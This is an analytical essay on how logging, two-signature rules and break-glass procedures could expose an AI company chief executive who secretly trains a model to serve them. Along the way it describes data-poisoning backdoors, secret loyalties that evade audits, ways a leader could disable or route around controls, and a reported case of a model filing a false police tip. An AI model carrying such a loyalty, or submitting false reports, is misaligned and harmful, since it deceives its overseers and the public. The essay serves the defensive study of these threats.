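# Training-integrity controls as tripwires that make executive override visible

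## What training-integrity controls are and why a chief executive can override them

A training-integrity control is a rule or technical measure that prevents or reveals secret or unauthorised changes to an AI model's training data, code, objectives or weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned). Examples include requiring engineers to get approval before altering a dataset, limiting who can open the model's files, and keeping records and carrying out inspections so that other people can check the work afterwards. Researchers propose these controls as a defence against foreign spies, dishonest employees and the heads of AI companies. They may offer less protection against a chief executive, who has authority over the people who run the controls and can switch them off.

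### How a model gets its goals, and where someone could change them

Developers shape the behaviour of a frontier model, one of the most advanced general-purpose models of the day, by training it in stages rather than typing in a list of goals. In pre-training, they run trillions of tokens (word fragments) of text and code through the model and adjust its weights so that it gets better at predicting the next token. This gives the model broad knowledge but no settled way of behaving. In post-training, staff give it examples of good answers to imitate, then have it produce its own answers and adjust the weights to favour those that people or other models rate highly. A written specification of how the finished model should behave guides this work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, calls such a document a "model spec"; Anthropic, the developer of the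 Claude models, calls its own a constitution.

Someone who wants to change the model secretly can attempt this at any of these points. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats poisoned training data as the main danger. An attacker who targets pre-training need not work at the company, because it may be enough to plant malicious text on public websites and wait for the developer to collect it. The paper cites a finding by Anthropic researchers that 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger) in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At about 1,150 tokens each, that is about 287,000 tokens. If the developer's filter catches 99.9 per cent of the poisoned text, the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion. This calculation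 assumes that larger models need no more poisoned documents than smaller ones. It also leaves out the attacker's main handicap, which is having no way to know what the developer will collect and use.

An insider can tamper with training more effectively than an outsider. Post-training data is mostly private, so tampering with it usually requires a job at the company, but someone with that access can read the filters and write examples that will pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies vet this data less carefully than they vet text from the internet. An insider might instead rewrite the training code or the specification, or swap the finished weights for a set prepared elsewhere.

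The change that most concerns these authors is a secret loyalty, a model's deliberately trained and undisclosed tendency to advance a particular person's or group's interests. The 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls whoever benefits the "principal" and includes an AI company executive as one possibility. A secret loyalty can be crude, such as a single action triggered by a password. Banerjee and Aarne most fear a form that needs no trigger, in which the model works out for itself, across many situations, how to help its principal without getting caught.

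By definition, a secret loyalty is both hidden and intended. If a model's published specification included an instruction to favour its maker, customers, journalists and regulators could read it and object, and according to the position paper, market pressure and public scrutiny might deal with such a loyalty. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company described this as unintended. If so, Grok had no secret loyalty in this sense, though a deliberate one might have looked much the same from outside.

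Forethought singles out executives because secret loyalties in AI models could spread. Once AI systems do most of a company's research, its head could direct them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation could do the same to its successors, until models with the hidden loyalty were working in governments and armed forces.

### The controls

The two reports recommend overlapping measures. Forethought chose its measures with senior executives in mind, because it considers them the most significant threat. Banerjee and Aarne consider a wider range of attackers and think nation-states are the most likely.

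| Control | What it does | Where the reports would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval | Holds back a sensitive change until a second authorised person signs it | Banerjee and Aarne: changes to datasets and data filters, and the release of a model. Forethought: use of models that lack the usual safety restrictions |
| Separation of duties | Divides training, review and release among people so that no one controls the whole chain | Forethought: different human teams for different stages, even after AI can do the work. Banerjee and Aarne: different teams for different stages of data filtering |
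| Access limits | Restrict who can open or alter the data, code and weights | Both reports: throughout development |
| Fingerprint | Gives a file a short computed value that changes if the file changes | Forethought: the weights, immediately after training. Banerjee and Aarne: regular checks that the model in use is the approved one |
| Tamper-evident log | Records who changed or approved what, in a form that exposes later alterations | Banerjee and Aarne: every transformation of the training data, and every release |
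| Data audit | Searches the training data for poisoned material and traces where the data came from | Both reports: before and after training |
| Model audit | Tests the model's behaviour, and inspects its weights, for hidden objectives | Forethought: independent auditors with access to the data, code and change history. Banerjee and Aarne: every saved version, not only the last |

Some of these controls work better than others. A fingerprint works for a finished model, but the weights change constantly during training, so there is no stable value to compare against. Banerjee and Aarne think that behavioural tests alone are unlikely to uncover a backdoor or a sophisticated secret loyalty, and they describe data auditing as significantly underdeveloped. With separation of duties, if each team knows only its own part, the few people who understand the whole pipeline gain power.

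Developers have taken up parts of the programme. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, Anthropic aims to check its training data systematically against its constitution by October 2026. By January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI systems to search them for signs that insiders, outside attackers or AI models have manipulated training.

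Nearly all of these measures slow people down, as both reports acknowledge. This is a political problem as well as an engineering one, because a control that takes up hours of researchers' time every week gives a chief executive a respectable reason to remove it. Forethought puts effort into controls that impose little burden partly because removing them is harder to justify.

### Where the chief executive's power over them comes from

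An override is a leader's use of authority or access to bypass a control or have it switched off. A chief executive with the right password can do this alone, but one who has never used the training system can still tell someone with the password to do it.

The chief executive's most basic source of authority is the power to hire and fire. Every control in the table depends at some point on an employee, such as the second signer, the auditor or the engineer who sets permissions. The chief executive can promote, reassign or dismiss these people, directly or through their managers, and can replace a signer who refuses with one who will agree. Because signers know this, the chief executive may never need to replace one. Forethought expects employees would find it hard to stop a chief executive from obtaining unrestricted access to powerful models even if they wanted to.

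A chief executive can also override a control less visibly, through the budget. An audit needs staff, time and computing power, and it can lapse if it lacks any of these, even if nobody cancels it. Leaders have a large say in how a company divides its computing power, so they can give one team too little and their own project more. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the company's safety policy and whose duties include overseeing whether that work has sufficient resources. The chief executive is therefore not the only person overseeing those resources, although the officer is also an employee.

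Administrator rights let someone change other people's access, alter settings or turn off recording. Forethought worries that senior executives may already hold these rights or may demand them, perhaps by arguing that monitoring slows them down or creates legal liability. Banerjee (2026) goes further in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, stating as a general fact that senior executives and technical leads at the frontier companies have direct access to training infrastructure and can bypass security and monitoring requirements. He names no company, so this is better read as an informed judgement than as a finding about any particular firm. It probably applies more to a founder who still writes code than to a chief executive with a finance background, though the latter can still give orders to an administrator.

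A chief executive may also be able to rewrite the policy that requires the control, so that the forbidden act becomes permitted. The extent of this power depends on who else must agree. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. The company then publishes the new version with a record of what changed. The chief executive and the officer have more freedom when making decisions under the policy. They make the final judgement on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and normally inform the board and the trust afterwards. They need approval from both bodies beforehand only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison with the risks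 that other developers pose.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since it published the first in 2023. These frameworks can change. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it to keeping the risks from its models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026, explaining openly that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace. The commentator thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that because the company can change the policy's contents at any time, the whole arrangement rests on trust. This slightly overstates what the chief executive can do alone, because the board approves the framework. But lesser rules, such as who may sign for a dataset or how long the company keeps a log, need not go to the board.

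The current policy addresses the chief executive directly in one place. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends controls or monitoring strong enough to stop insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around a company's rules on the internal use of its models. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally.

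The last source of authority is the power to define an emergency. Most approval systems need an exception for urgent cases, since an engineer repairing a failing system at night cannot always wait for a second signature. Whoever decides what counts as urgent also decides when the ordinary rule applies. In a company, that person may well be the chief executive, who could point to a break-in, a rival's sudden advance or a government request. Forethought discusses emergencies mainly for heads of state, who might deploy AI under emergency powers with little oversight, but it also expects company leaders to cite security when they ask for exclusive access to powerful systems.

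All five powers are strongest inside the company. Forethought points out that a chief executive cannot unilaterally remove government oversight. Other powerful people also have reason to defend a safeguard if they would lose information or influence without it.

### Four ways an override can turn out

Suppose a chief executive wants to secretly add examples to a post-training dataset to bias the model towards their own interests. The company requires two signatures for any change to that dataset and keeps a log.

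The override may be blocked. The second signer refuses, the system offers no other way in, and the batch stays out.

The override may be open, in which case the batch goes in, but a watcher (a person, body or AI system that receives the record and could respond) learns that someone has bypassed the control.

An override may be recorded but go unnoticed. The log has an entry with one signature instead of the required two, but nobody reads it, or someone does and assumes it is a clerical error.

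An override may leave no record if the chief executive had the logging turned off beforehand, used an account the log did not cover, or had the entry deleted when nobody outside the company held a copy.

An override can move from one of these groups to another. An auditor who reads the neglected entry a year later brings the override into the open, but this may be too late to matter if the model has already helped train its successor. Pretexts make overrides harder to sort. Everyone may know that the chief executive granted an exemption from the two-signature rule but believe a plausible, false reason for it, so that the override is open but its purpose is hidden.

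A tripwire is a control valued for alerting others when someone crosses it, even if it doesn't stop that person. A two-signature rule can be a barrier to a junior engineer but is at best a tripwire for the chief executive. It works as a tripwire only if the override becomes known while someone can still respond.

On the tripwire view, controls that a chief executive can override are still worth having because they make the override visible to employees, directors or officials, who can react to it. The prospect of that reaction may also deter the attempt. Banerjee argues that the goal is to make a secret loyalty hard enough to install, and the consequences of discovery severe enough, that rational people do not try.

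The opposing view is that a leader can use the same authority to weaken the tripwire before crossing it, whether slowly, quietly or under a pretext. By the time they make the secret change, the control may still formally exist but no longer work.

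## How an override becomes a record that others can read

A tripwire needs a record that the chief executive cannot quietly remove, kept where other people will look. Cryptographers worked out most of how to make such a record decades ago, for purposes unrelated to AI. Ensuring that others look at it depends on people and is much less settled.

### From a request to a log entry

Suppose a company wants to put a model through an extra stage of post-training. An engineer writes a change request, a short file that specifies the dataset, the training code and the version of the model to start from. The engineer then signs the request digitally, using a private key to compute a signature from its text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this engineer's key signed the request and that no word of it has changed since.

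A second authorised person reads the request and signs it too, and the training system will not start the job without both signatures. Google does something similar for ordinary software. *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, describes a check that runs before a program can start on Borg, Google's system for running jobs across its machines. At least one engineer other than the author has to approve most source code, and the check applies even to employees who otherwise have permission to run the program.

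The system then computes fingerprints of the dataset, the code and the starting weights, and of the new weights after the stage finishes. A fingerprint made with SHA-256, a widely used hash function, is 32 bytes long whether the file is a paragraph or several terabytes, and nobody can reconstruct a large file from it. A company can therefore share fingerprints with an outsider without revealing its data. An auditor who later gets access to the dataset can recompute the fingerprint to confirm that it is the same file.

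Because weights change at every step of training, the company has to choose when to fingerprint them. Banerjee and Aarne propose signed records of each saved version and its data sources, settings and test results. They also consider keeping the weights, data batch and random seeds from every step, but expect this to take too much storage. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would need 200,000 terabytes.

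Fingerprints can establish which dataset the company declared and which weights came out, but even a complete set doesn't prove that training on that dataset produced those weights. An auditor could test this by repeating the training run, but the same run can give slightly different weights each time, so a mismatch does not establish foul play. Banerjee and Aarne want research into training that anyone can reproduce exactly. For ordinary software, Google reduces the problem by building programs in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request the build. That environment issues a signed certificate linking the finished program to its source code. A comparable training system would write its own log entries and keep them out of reach of the people using it.

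### Making later alterations detectable

If the log is an ordinary file, its administrator can delete a line. Haber and Stornetta addressed a version of this problem in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), where they wanted to prove that a document existed on a certain date even if the service that dated it was willing to cheat. One of their solutions was to link each certificate to the one before, so that nobody could insert a backdated certificate without having to change later ones that other customers already held.

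A log can use the same idea by including the previous entry's fingerprint in each new entry, which forms a hash chain. In a toy version, each entry is a number, and its fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the new number and keeping the last two digits. The chain starts from zero. In the right-hand columns, someone has changed the second entry from 30 to 31 to hide a missing signature.

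| Entry | Original number | Original fingerprint | Altered number | Altered fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Approval of the base model | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2. New dataset, one signature | 30 | 14 | 31 | 15 |
| 3. Test results | 45 | 43 | 45 | 50 |
| 4. Release | 20 | 21 | 20 | 70 |

The small change to entry 2 alters every fingerprint after it. Someone could easily find a different entry with the same two-digit fingerprint, so real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make that search infeasible.

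However, the altered columns are consistent with each other. If the person who changed entry 2 also controls the log, they can recompute everything that follows, and a newcomer who checks the arithmetic will find nothing wrong. The change comes to light only if somebody else already has the number 21. This is why independent copies matter. A single fingerprint, held by someone the chief executive cannot command, is enough to protect the whole history up to that point. In 1995, Haber and Stornetta's company, Surety, began printing such a fingerprint every week in the classified advertisements of the *New York Times*. To rewrite its records unnoticed, Surety would have had to change newspapers already in libraries.

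Hash chains are slow to check. To confirm that an early entry belongs to a log of a million, an auditor has to recompute the chain from that entry to the end. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. Take four entries, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function:

- H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D) are the fingerprints of the entries.
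- H(AB) is the fingerprint of H(A) and H(B) together, and H(CD) is the fingerprint of H(C) and H(D) together.
- The root is the fingerprint of H(AB) and H(CD) together.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives the auditor C, H(D) and H(AB). The auditor computes H(C), combines it with H(D) to get H(CD), combines that with H(AB), and compares the result with the root they already hold. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries contains about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes.

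The tree also lets an auditor quickly check that nobody has changed earlier entries. Suppose the log has grown from four entries to eight since the auditor's last visit. The old root is now the fingerprint of the new tree's left half. The operator supplies the fingerprint of the right half, and the auditor combines it with the old root. If the result matches the new root, the first four entries are unchanged.

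Crosby and Wallach built a system around these two proofs in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009). They assumed that nobody trusts the log's operator, and that auditors repeatedly demand proof that particular entries are still there and that today's log extends yesterday's. On their account, tamper evidence depends on the auditing as much as on the data structure. Unless an auditor keeps an old root and later compares it with the current log, the operator can rewrite the log without being detected.

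The web already uses a system of this kind. When a browser connects to a site, it checks a certificate from a certificate authority that vouches for the site's identity. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued a false certificate for Google's domains. Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency, under which authorities submit certificates to public logs built as Merkle trees, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates without evidence of logging. An authority can still issue a certificate it shouldn't, but the domain's owner has a chance to see it. In September 2015 Google found in these logs a google.com certificate that it had never requested, issued under one of the security company Symantec's brands.

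That is close to what a tripwire for a chief executive would have to do. One large difference is that domain owners have an obvious reason to search public logs for their own names, whereas an AI company's training log would be private and few people would have a reason to read it. The company could still send the root each day to its board, an outside auditor and a regulator without revealing anything about its data. The recipients would need to compare the roots they received, because a dishonest operator could keep two logs and send different recipients different roots. Forethought similarly recommends saving a finished model's fingerprint in several safe places, but the extra copies add little if the chief executive controls all of those places.

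Hashes can prove what someone entered in a log and that the entry has not changed since an outsider last took a copy. They cannot prove that the entry was true when someone wrote it, or that the log is complete. If a training run took place on a system that the log does not cover, the log will have no entry for it.

### Emergency access that sets off an alarm

Security engineers use a "break-glass" procedure for emergencies that cannot wait for a second signature. The name comes from fire alarms that work only after someone breaks the cover. The procedure lets a person bypass the control immediately, but makes it hard to do so without being noticed.

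On Borg, a developer can set an emergency flag that lets a program run even if nobody has reviewed it. Google requires a written justification. The system logs the job's details with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both the central security team and the team responsible for the service. Notifying the service's team is useful because they can probably tell whether there was an emergency.

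The alarm also repeats, because a separate process checks running programs against the current rules at least once a day. It checks programs started through the emergency procedure too, and notifies the service's owners of any program that doesn't comply. An exception made for an hour-long emergency therefore can't become permanent without the owners being notified.

Google sells a version of this to its cloud customers. According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (GKE, Distributed Cloud)*, the system automatically logs every use of emergency access, whether or not the program being deployed would have broken the customer's rules. The log works as a tripwire only if the customer inspects it by hand or sets up an automatic alert.

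Google's internal design lets services with an approved exception run under looser rules or, in rare cases, with the check turned off. Google also acknowledges that reviewing code before it runs does not suit the "iterative development of machine learning code", where it uses alternative controls that it does not describe. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) present Binary Authorization as part of how Google currently secures its software, but the design suits a finished product better than the daily experiments through which researchers train a model.

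### An executive orders an extra stage of training

Here is how these pieces would work against a chief executive. A model has finished its approved training. The last log entry contains the fingerprint of its weights, and an outside auditor has a copy of the root. Before release, the chief executive wants one more stage of post-training on a small dataset that an aide prepared. The policy requires a second signature from the head of data review.

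If the chief executive orders the head of data review to sign, the log gains an entry that looks normal, with a request, two valid signatures and a full set of fingerprints. The approver's signature shows that someone used the approver's key, but not whether anyone ordered the approval. The approver and the aide know what happened, and the override stays hidden unless one of them talks or an auditor decides to examine the dataset. The entry would still help an investigator, since it identifies two people to question and records which data the company declared. It would help more if the form required the approver to state who had requested the change, because the approver would then have to name the chief executive or sign a false statement.

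If the approver refuses, the chief executive could replace them, but this leaves more evidence in more places. The personnel department has a record of the reassignment. If changes to the list of authorised signers are logged, the log shows that a new signer was added shortly before they approved an unusual dataset. The former approver knows that they refused, and their colleagues know that they left. Each of these people may know only part of the story, and reorganisations are common, but an auditor who compares the dates has reason to ask whether the approver was replaced to get the dataset approved.

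Emergency access leaves the clearest record. In a design like Google's, the entry contains the name of whoever invoked it, a written reason and a snapshot of the code, and two teams are notified immediately. The reason may be a pretext. For example, the chief executive might write that the model has a security flaw that must be fixed before release, but this still gives the security team a specific claim to check.

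The chief executive could also change the policy so that this kind of dataset needs only one signature. The training log would then contain nothing irregular, because the entry would comply with the rule in force. The evidence would be in the policy's history. Google treats any change to a service's security rules as a code change that someone else must review. Under that model, at least one other person sees the change, and both the old and new versions are kept.

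In all four cases the extra stage produces new weights with a new fingerprint. If the chief executive has the stage run without an entry, the model the company is about to release will not match the last approved version, and a check at release will fail. Someone would then have to explain the failure or override that check as well, though the failure wouldn't show what had changed or who had changed it. The stage also uses chips, and the team that allocates them may have its own records. Forethought recommends that AI projects share information about who is using AI systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power, partly so that others can notice uses like this.

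Emergency access leaves the most evidence for watchers, so a leader with something to hide has the least reason to use it. Ordering a subordinate to sign leaves the most ordinary-looking record. This is a problem for the view that the controls work as tripwires. When a leader gives such an order, detection depends mainly on the subordinate, and the log helps by ensuring that a subordinate has to be involved.

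### Recorded, noticed and understood

A log can ensure that an override is recorded, but not that a watcher notices or understands it. An override is recorded when there is an entry that a watcher could read. The watcher notices it when they pick that entry out from the rest, and understands it when they realise that someone bypassed a control and have some idea why.

A case from 2026 shows that an organization can hold a record without understanding it, although the case concerns an AI's action and not an executive's. In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described incidents of this kind on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police had a record of the tip, outside Anthropic's control, from the moment it arrived. But whoever or whatever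 sorted the tip marked it as spam without recognizing what it was, and about two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported what had happened. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The volume of records makes this worse. According to an account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report by ai.rud.is (2026), an automated monitor at some point sees roughly half of the text that the company's AI agents handle in one of its main categories of use. A second stage removes false alarms and passes about 50 sequences of actions a week to researchers for manual review. The account adds that monitoring did not cover all agent use and was simple to disable. On August 31, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally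 running agents with weaker protections. These systems look for misbehaviour by AI models, so they would catch an executive's override only if an agent carried it out and a monitor recognised it as suspicious.

Records can also sit unread because of a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's safety filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months. The setting that stopped the filters from blocking messages also stopped them from logging what they would have flagged, so the lack of warnings made it look as if nothing was wrong. But Anthropic had kept the conversations. When it discovered the gap, it searched them and found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. Keeping raw records doesn't help people discover a gap sooner, but it lets them investigate what happened once they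 do.

An override is hardest to understand when it consists of data. A log may accurately record that an employee added 5,000 examples, but a reviewer may read every one without seeing their purpose. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which an AI judge could not filter out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it would produce.

Testing a finished model is often less effective than checking its training data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour a particular politician. A set of standard tests, run without access to the weights, detected the loyalty 0 per cent of the time unless the auditor knew whom it served, whereas an AI monitor reading the training data picked out poisoned examples. This makes it more important to keep records of training and for somebody to read them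 in time to stop the release.

### What the companies say they record

Anthropic has published the most detail about its plans. In October 2024 it set out non-binding plans for stronger security, many of which it said were already in place. Anyone wanting access to model weights would need a hardware security key, a written justification and another employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. The company would collect its main security logs in one place and search them automatically. Its later report on implementing these protections lists two-party authorisation and formal procedures for managing changes. Anthropic says there that the security measures are meant to protect weights from non-state attackers, which is a different task from exposing a leader who tampers with training.

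In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the standard behind those protections. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to address, but the change excluded sophisticated insiders in general. An executive with administrator rights seems to fit that description. Anthropic still uses protections at this level for its most powerful models.

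The central records that Anthropic plans for January 2027 would come much closer to a training-integrity log. The goal covers "insiders (both human and AI)" but does not mention executives. It also does not specify who would hold copies, or who would be alerted to concerning behaviour by the chief executive.

Anthropic's other goal was to check its training data against its constitution. The company reviewed a representative sample of its post-training data and the rewards it uses to shape the model, found nothing that its existing reviews were not already catching, and stopped doing this routinely. A more recent repeat also found nothing, and the company retired the goal on October 19. This is decent evidence that the data had no widespread faults, but weaker evidence that it had no small, deliberate insertion. If 250 planted examples sat among a million, a random check of 1,000 would have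 about a 78 per cent chance of missing them all.

*Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which addresses the theft of model weights, describes an internal OpenAI service that sends access requests to designated approvers. Access to storage containing model weights requires approval from more than one person and expires unless someone renews it. Such a system can show who was able to open the files in a given month, but not necessarily what training they ran.

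Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also mostly concerned with theft, and sets security levels using a scale from the research organisation RAND. Google's description of Borg is more specific about records. The rules it describes apply to employees acting alone, whatever their motive, and make no exception for senior employees. But the document does not mention executives, and the training code that matters most here may fall under alternative controls that it does not describe.

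Outsiders mostly read the companies' own accounts of their controls. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section containing that claim. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that they worked solely from the company's internal version of the report and that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic has since committed to placing independent evaluators inside the company with deeper access to internal information.

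An internal audit team could go further by testing the logs directly. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose that such a team check logging, access limits and the controls on overrides, and report to the board. They found little evidence that independent checks at AI companies currently cover these controls. Most existing checks test particular models or certify general security.

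## The case for controls that only reveal an override

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader trying to seize power could remove many of the safeguards it recommends against secret loyalties, but it recommends them anyway. Its reasons are the first part of the tripwire argument. The rest comes from other authors, several of whom wrote about kings, dictators and armies.

Forethought's main reason is that a control becomes harder to remove as it becomes established and well justified. It doesn't explain the mechanism in detail, but an example helps. If a company introduced a two-signature rule last week, the chief executive can drop it and few people will care. After two years, customers may have contracts that mention the rule, auditors may have a test for it, and new engineers may see it as the normal way to work. The chief executive would then have to explain its removal to all of them.

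Forethought also suggests that leaders might contemplate seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a Forethought co-author, says company leaders will quite probably use AI to increase their own influence gradually. He is less sure that one of them would take an egregious step such as ordering a secret loyalty. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, a figure he calls "very made up" and reaches by imagining two uncertain steps of about 40 per cent each. In that rough model, halving the chance of the egregious decision would halve the chance of a coup by that route.

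A control that the leader can override might still deter some misuse. Without a two-signature rule, a leader can have a biased dataset added through a routine request to an engineer. With the rule, the leader has to knowingly break it or pressure someone to sign, and some leaders who would have made the request without much thought would be unwilling to do either.

### When an override is worth attempting

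These controls wouldn't stop a leader who has already decided to override them. For that case the argument relies on deterrence, which Banerjee makes the goal of the whole defence. He says deterrence requires a credible way to detect the act and a credible response to it. Research on AI integrity can provide the detection, but the response depends on how institutions are designed.

Deterrence is possible here because a person deliberately creates a secret loyalty. The online essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* contrasts this with a model that develops bad goals by accident. A training process has nothing to lose, but an executive could lose money, a career, a reputation and their freedom. According to the essay, such a person won't make the attempt if the expected penalty exceeds the expected benefit.

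To put this in symbols, let G be what the leader gains if the override stays hidden, and C what they lose if it comes out and others respond. Let p be the chance that watchers both learn of the override in time and act on it. The leader gets G only if that doesn't happen, so the expected gain is (1 − p) × G. The attempt is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × G > p × C

or, after rearranging, when p is less than G / (G + C).

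If the leader would lose nine times as much from exposure as they would gain from success, they should expect to lose more than they gain from an attempt once the chance of exposure and response is above 10 per cent. If the loss and gain are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. A control can change this calculation without blocking anything, by raising the chance of exposure and response.

The formula also shows why Banerjee asks for two things, since p is the chance that someone detects the override multiplied by the chance that they then act on it. If watchers would detect 60 per cent of overrides but act on only half of those, p is 30 per cent. If they would never act, p is zero, however good the log is.

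Deterrence depends on the leader's own estimate of p, so leaders must know about a tripwire for it to deter them. An overconfident leader may go ahead against odds that would stop a cautious one. Some gains are also so large that almost no risk would deter a leader from pursuing them. The essay on schemer motivations suggests that many attackers might accept a 90 per cent risk of AI takeover for a 10 per cent chance of a loyal superintelligence. Exposure is a different risk from takeover, but only a p above 90 per cent would deter a leader with that appetite for risk. This seems the most serious limit on the deterrence argument. Deterrence works best on leaders with a comfortable position to lose and only a moderate amount to gain.

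#### What exposure would cost

Banerjee thinks defenders have to catch a secret loyalty only once for each person behind it. The company can fire a researcher it catches and retrain the model with more confidence, and the researcher can be prosecuted and shut out of every frontier developer. This applies less well to a chief executive, who normally decides whom to fire. For a chief executive, C depends on people they don't command, such as directors, prosecutors, large customers or staff the company can't easily replace.

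A secret loyalty points to a suspect because it favours somebody, but the evidence can be ambiguous. The essay describes several ways a model might come to favour its company's chief executive by accident, and mentions Grok's habit of looking up Elon Musk's views as a possible case. If accidental loyalties turn out to be common, a deliberate one will be easier to pass off as an accident. Investigators might then examine the model but not the executive, particularly if the executive is famous and so appears often in the training data.

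Records of training help most at this point. Suppose auditors find that a model favours the chief executive. An accident is a reasonable explanation if the log shows only ordinary approvals, but it is much harder to believe if the log shows that someone used emergency access a week before release to add a dataset from the chief executive's aide. In the second case, the control raises C as well as p, because it provides evidence of intent where there would otherwise be only an embarrassing quirk.

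The risk of exposure can also last for years. In the AXRP interview, Davidson proposes that every developer send a copy of its weights to a secure facility that it doesn't control. The developer couldn't delete that copy, and the facility could test it later with better methods. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that the developer might send a different model from the one it is running, and Davidson replies that fingerprints could settle this. If new tests had a 5 per cent chance each year of uncovering a given loyalty, the chance over ten years would be about 40 per cent. That should worry a leader, but only one who expects to be answerable to a court or a board by then.

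### How many people have to know

A leader who could do everything alone would leave only technical evidence. Controls can force the leader to involve other people, each of whom might talk. Davidson thinks an AI company could not simply ask its whole staff to keep quiet about a coup, because they are ordinary members of society and would tell someone.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that each person who has to know about an override has a 10 per cent chance of reporting it, and that each decides independently. With one such person, the leader faces a 10 per cent chance of a report. With eight, the chance that all stay silent is 0.9^8, or about 43 per cent, so the chance of at least one report is about 57 per cent, even though each person would probably stay silent.

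A control that doesn't block an override can be valued by how much it raises the chance that someone reports it. If each witness independently has a 10 per cent chance of reporting, a chief executive who needs only an aide to prepare and load a dataset faces a 10 per cent chance of a report. A two-signature rule adds the approver as a witness, which raises the chance to 19 per cent. If the approver refuses and the chief executive installs a new one, there are four witnesses: the aide, both approvers and whoever handles the reassignment. The chance of a report is then 34 per cent, though counting the former approver as a full witness is generous, because they may know only that they refused to sign.

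Separation of duties can also add witnesses. Davidson thinks the ideal conspiracy inside a company would include both the team that shapes the model's behaviour and the team that tests it. The first team could manage alone if it can read the testers' code, because it can then train the model to pass the tests. If the company keeps that code out of the first team's reach, the conspirators have to recruit a tester or risk the model failing tests they haven't seen.

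The calculation assumes that witnesses decide independently, and there are good reasons to doubt that. A leader picks accomplices for their loyalty. The witnesses may also own shares in the same company, fear the same manager and have heard the same explanation for the change, so whatever keeps one quiet will probably keep the others quiet.

The table shows the same calculation under three sets of assumptions. In every column, a single witness has a 10 per cent chance of reporting. The middle column assumes that half of all groups are entirely silent and that each member of the other groups reports independently with probability 0.2. The last column assumes that either all the witnesses report or none do.

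| Witnesses | Each decides independently | Half of groups are silent | All report or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 24% | 10% |
| 8 | 57% | 42% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 10% |

In the middle column, the chance cannot rise above 50 per cent, however many witnesses there are. In the last column, witnesses beyond the first do not raise the chance at all.

Larger groups can also make each member less likely to speak, because everyone assumes that somebody else will. If each member's probability of reporting fell from 10 per cent to 1.3 per cent as the group grew from one to eight, the leader would be no more likely to face a report than before. But one person's report can also encourage others to confirm it, although this helps only once somebody has made the first report.

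The witnesses should differ in their reasons for staying silent. Three employees who each report with probability 0.1, together with an outside auditor who reports half the time, give a 64 per cent chance that at least one will report, which is higher than with eight such employees. Forethought's list of people who should receive information about AI projects has this variety, with a significant number of employees, officials in the executive, independent auditors, and legislators from all major parties. A chief executive might win over any one of these groups, but what persuades an employee with shares is unlikely to persuade an opposition politician.

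### From private objections to joint action

One report of an override may not be enough, because an engineer who complains alone can lose their job. Fifty who complain together are difficult to dismiss, so people who privately object need to know that others object too. A control can help them learn this in a way that gossip can't.

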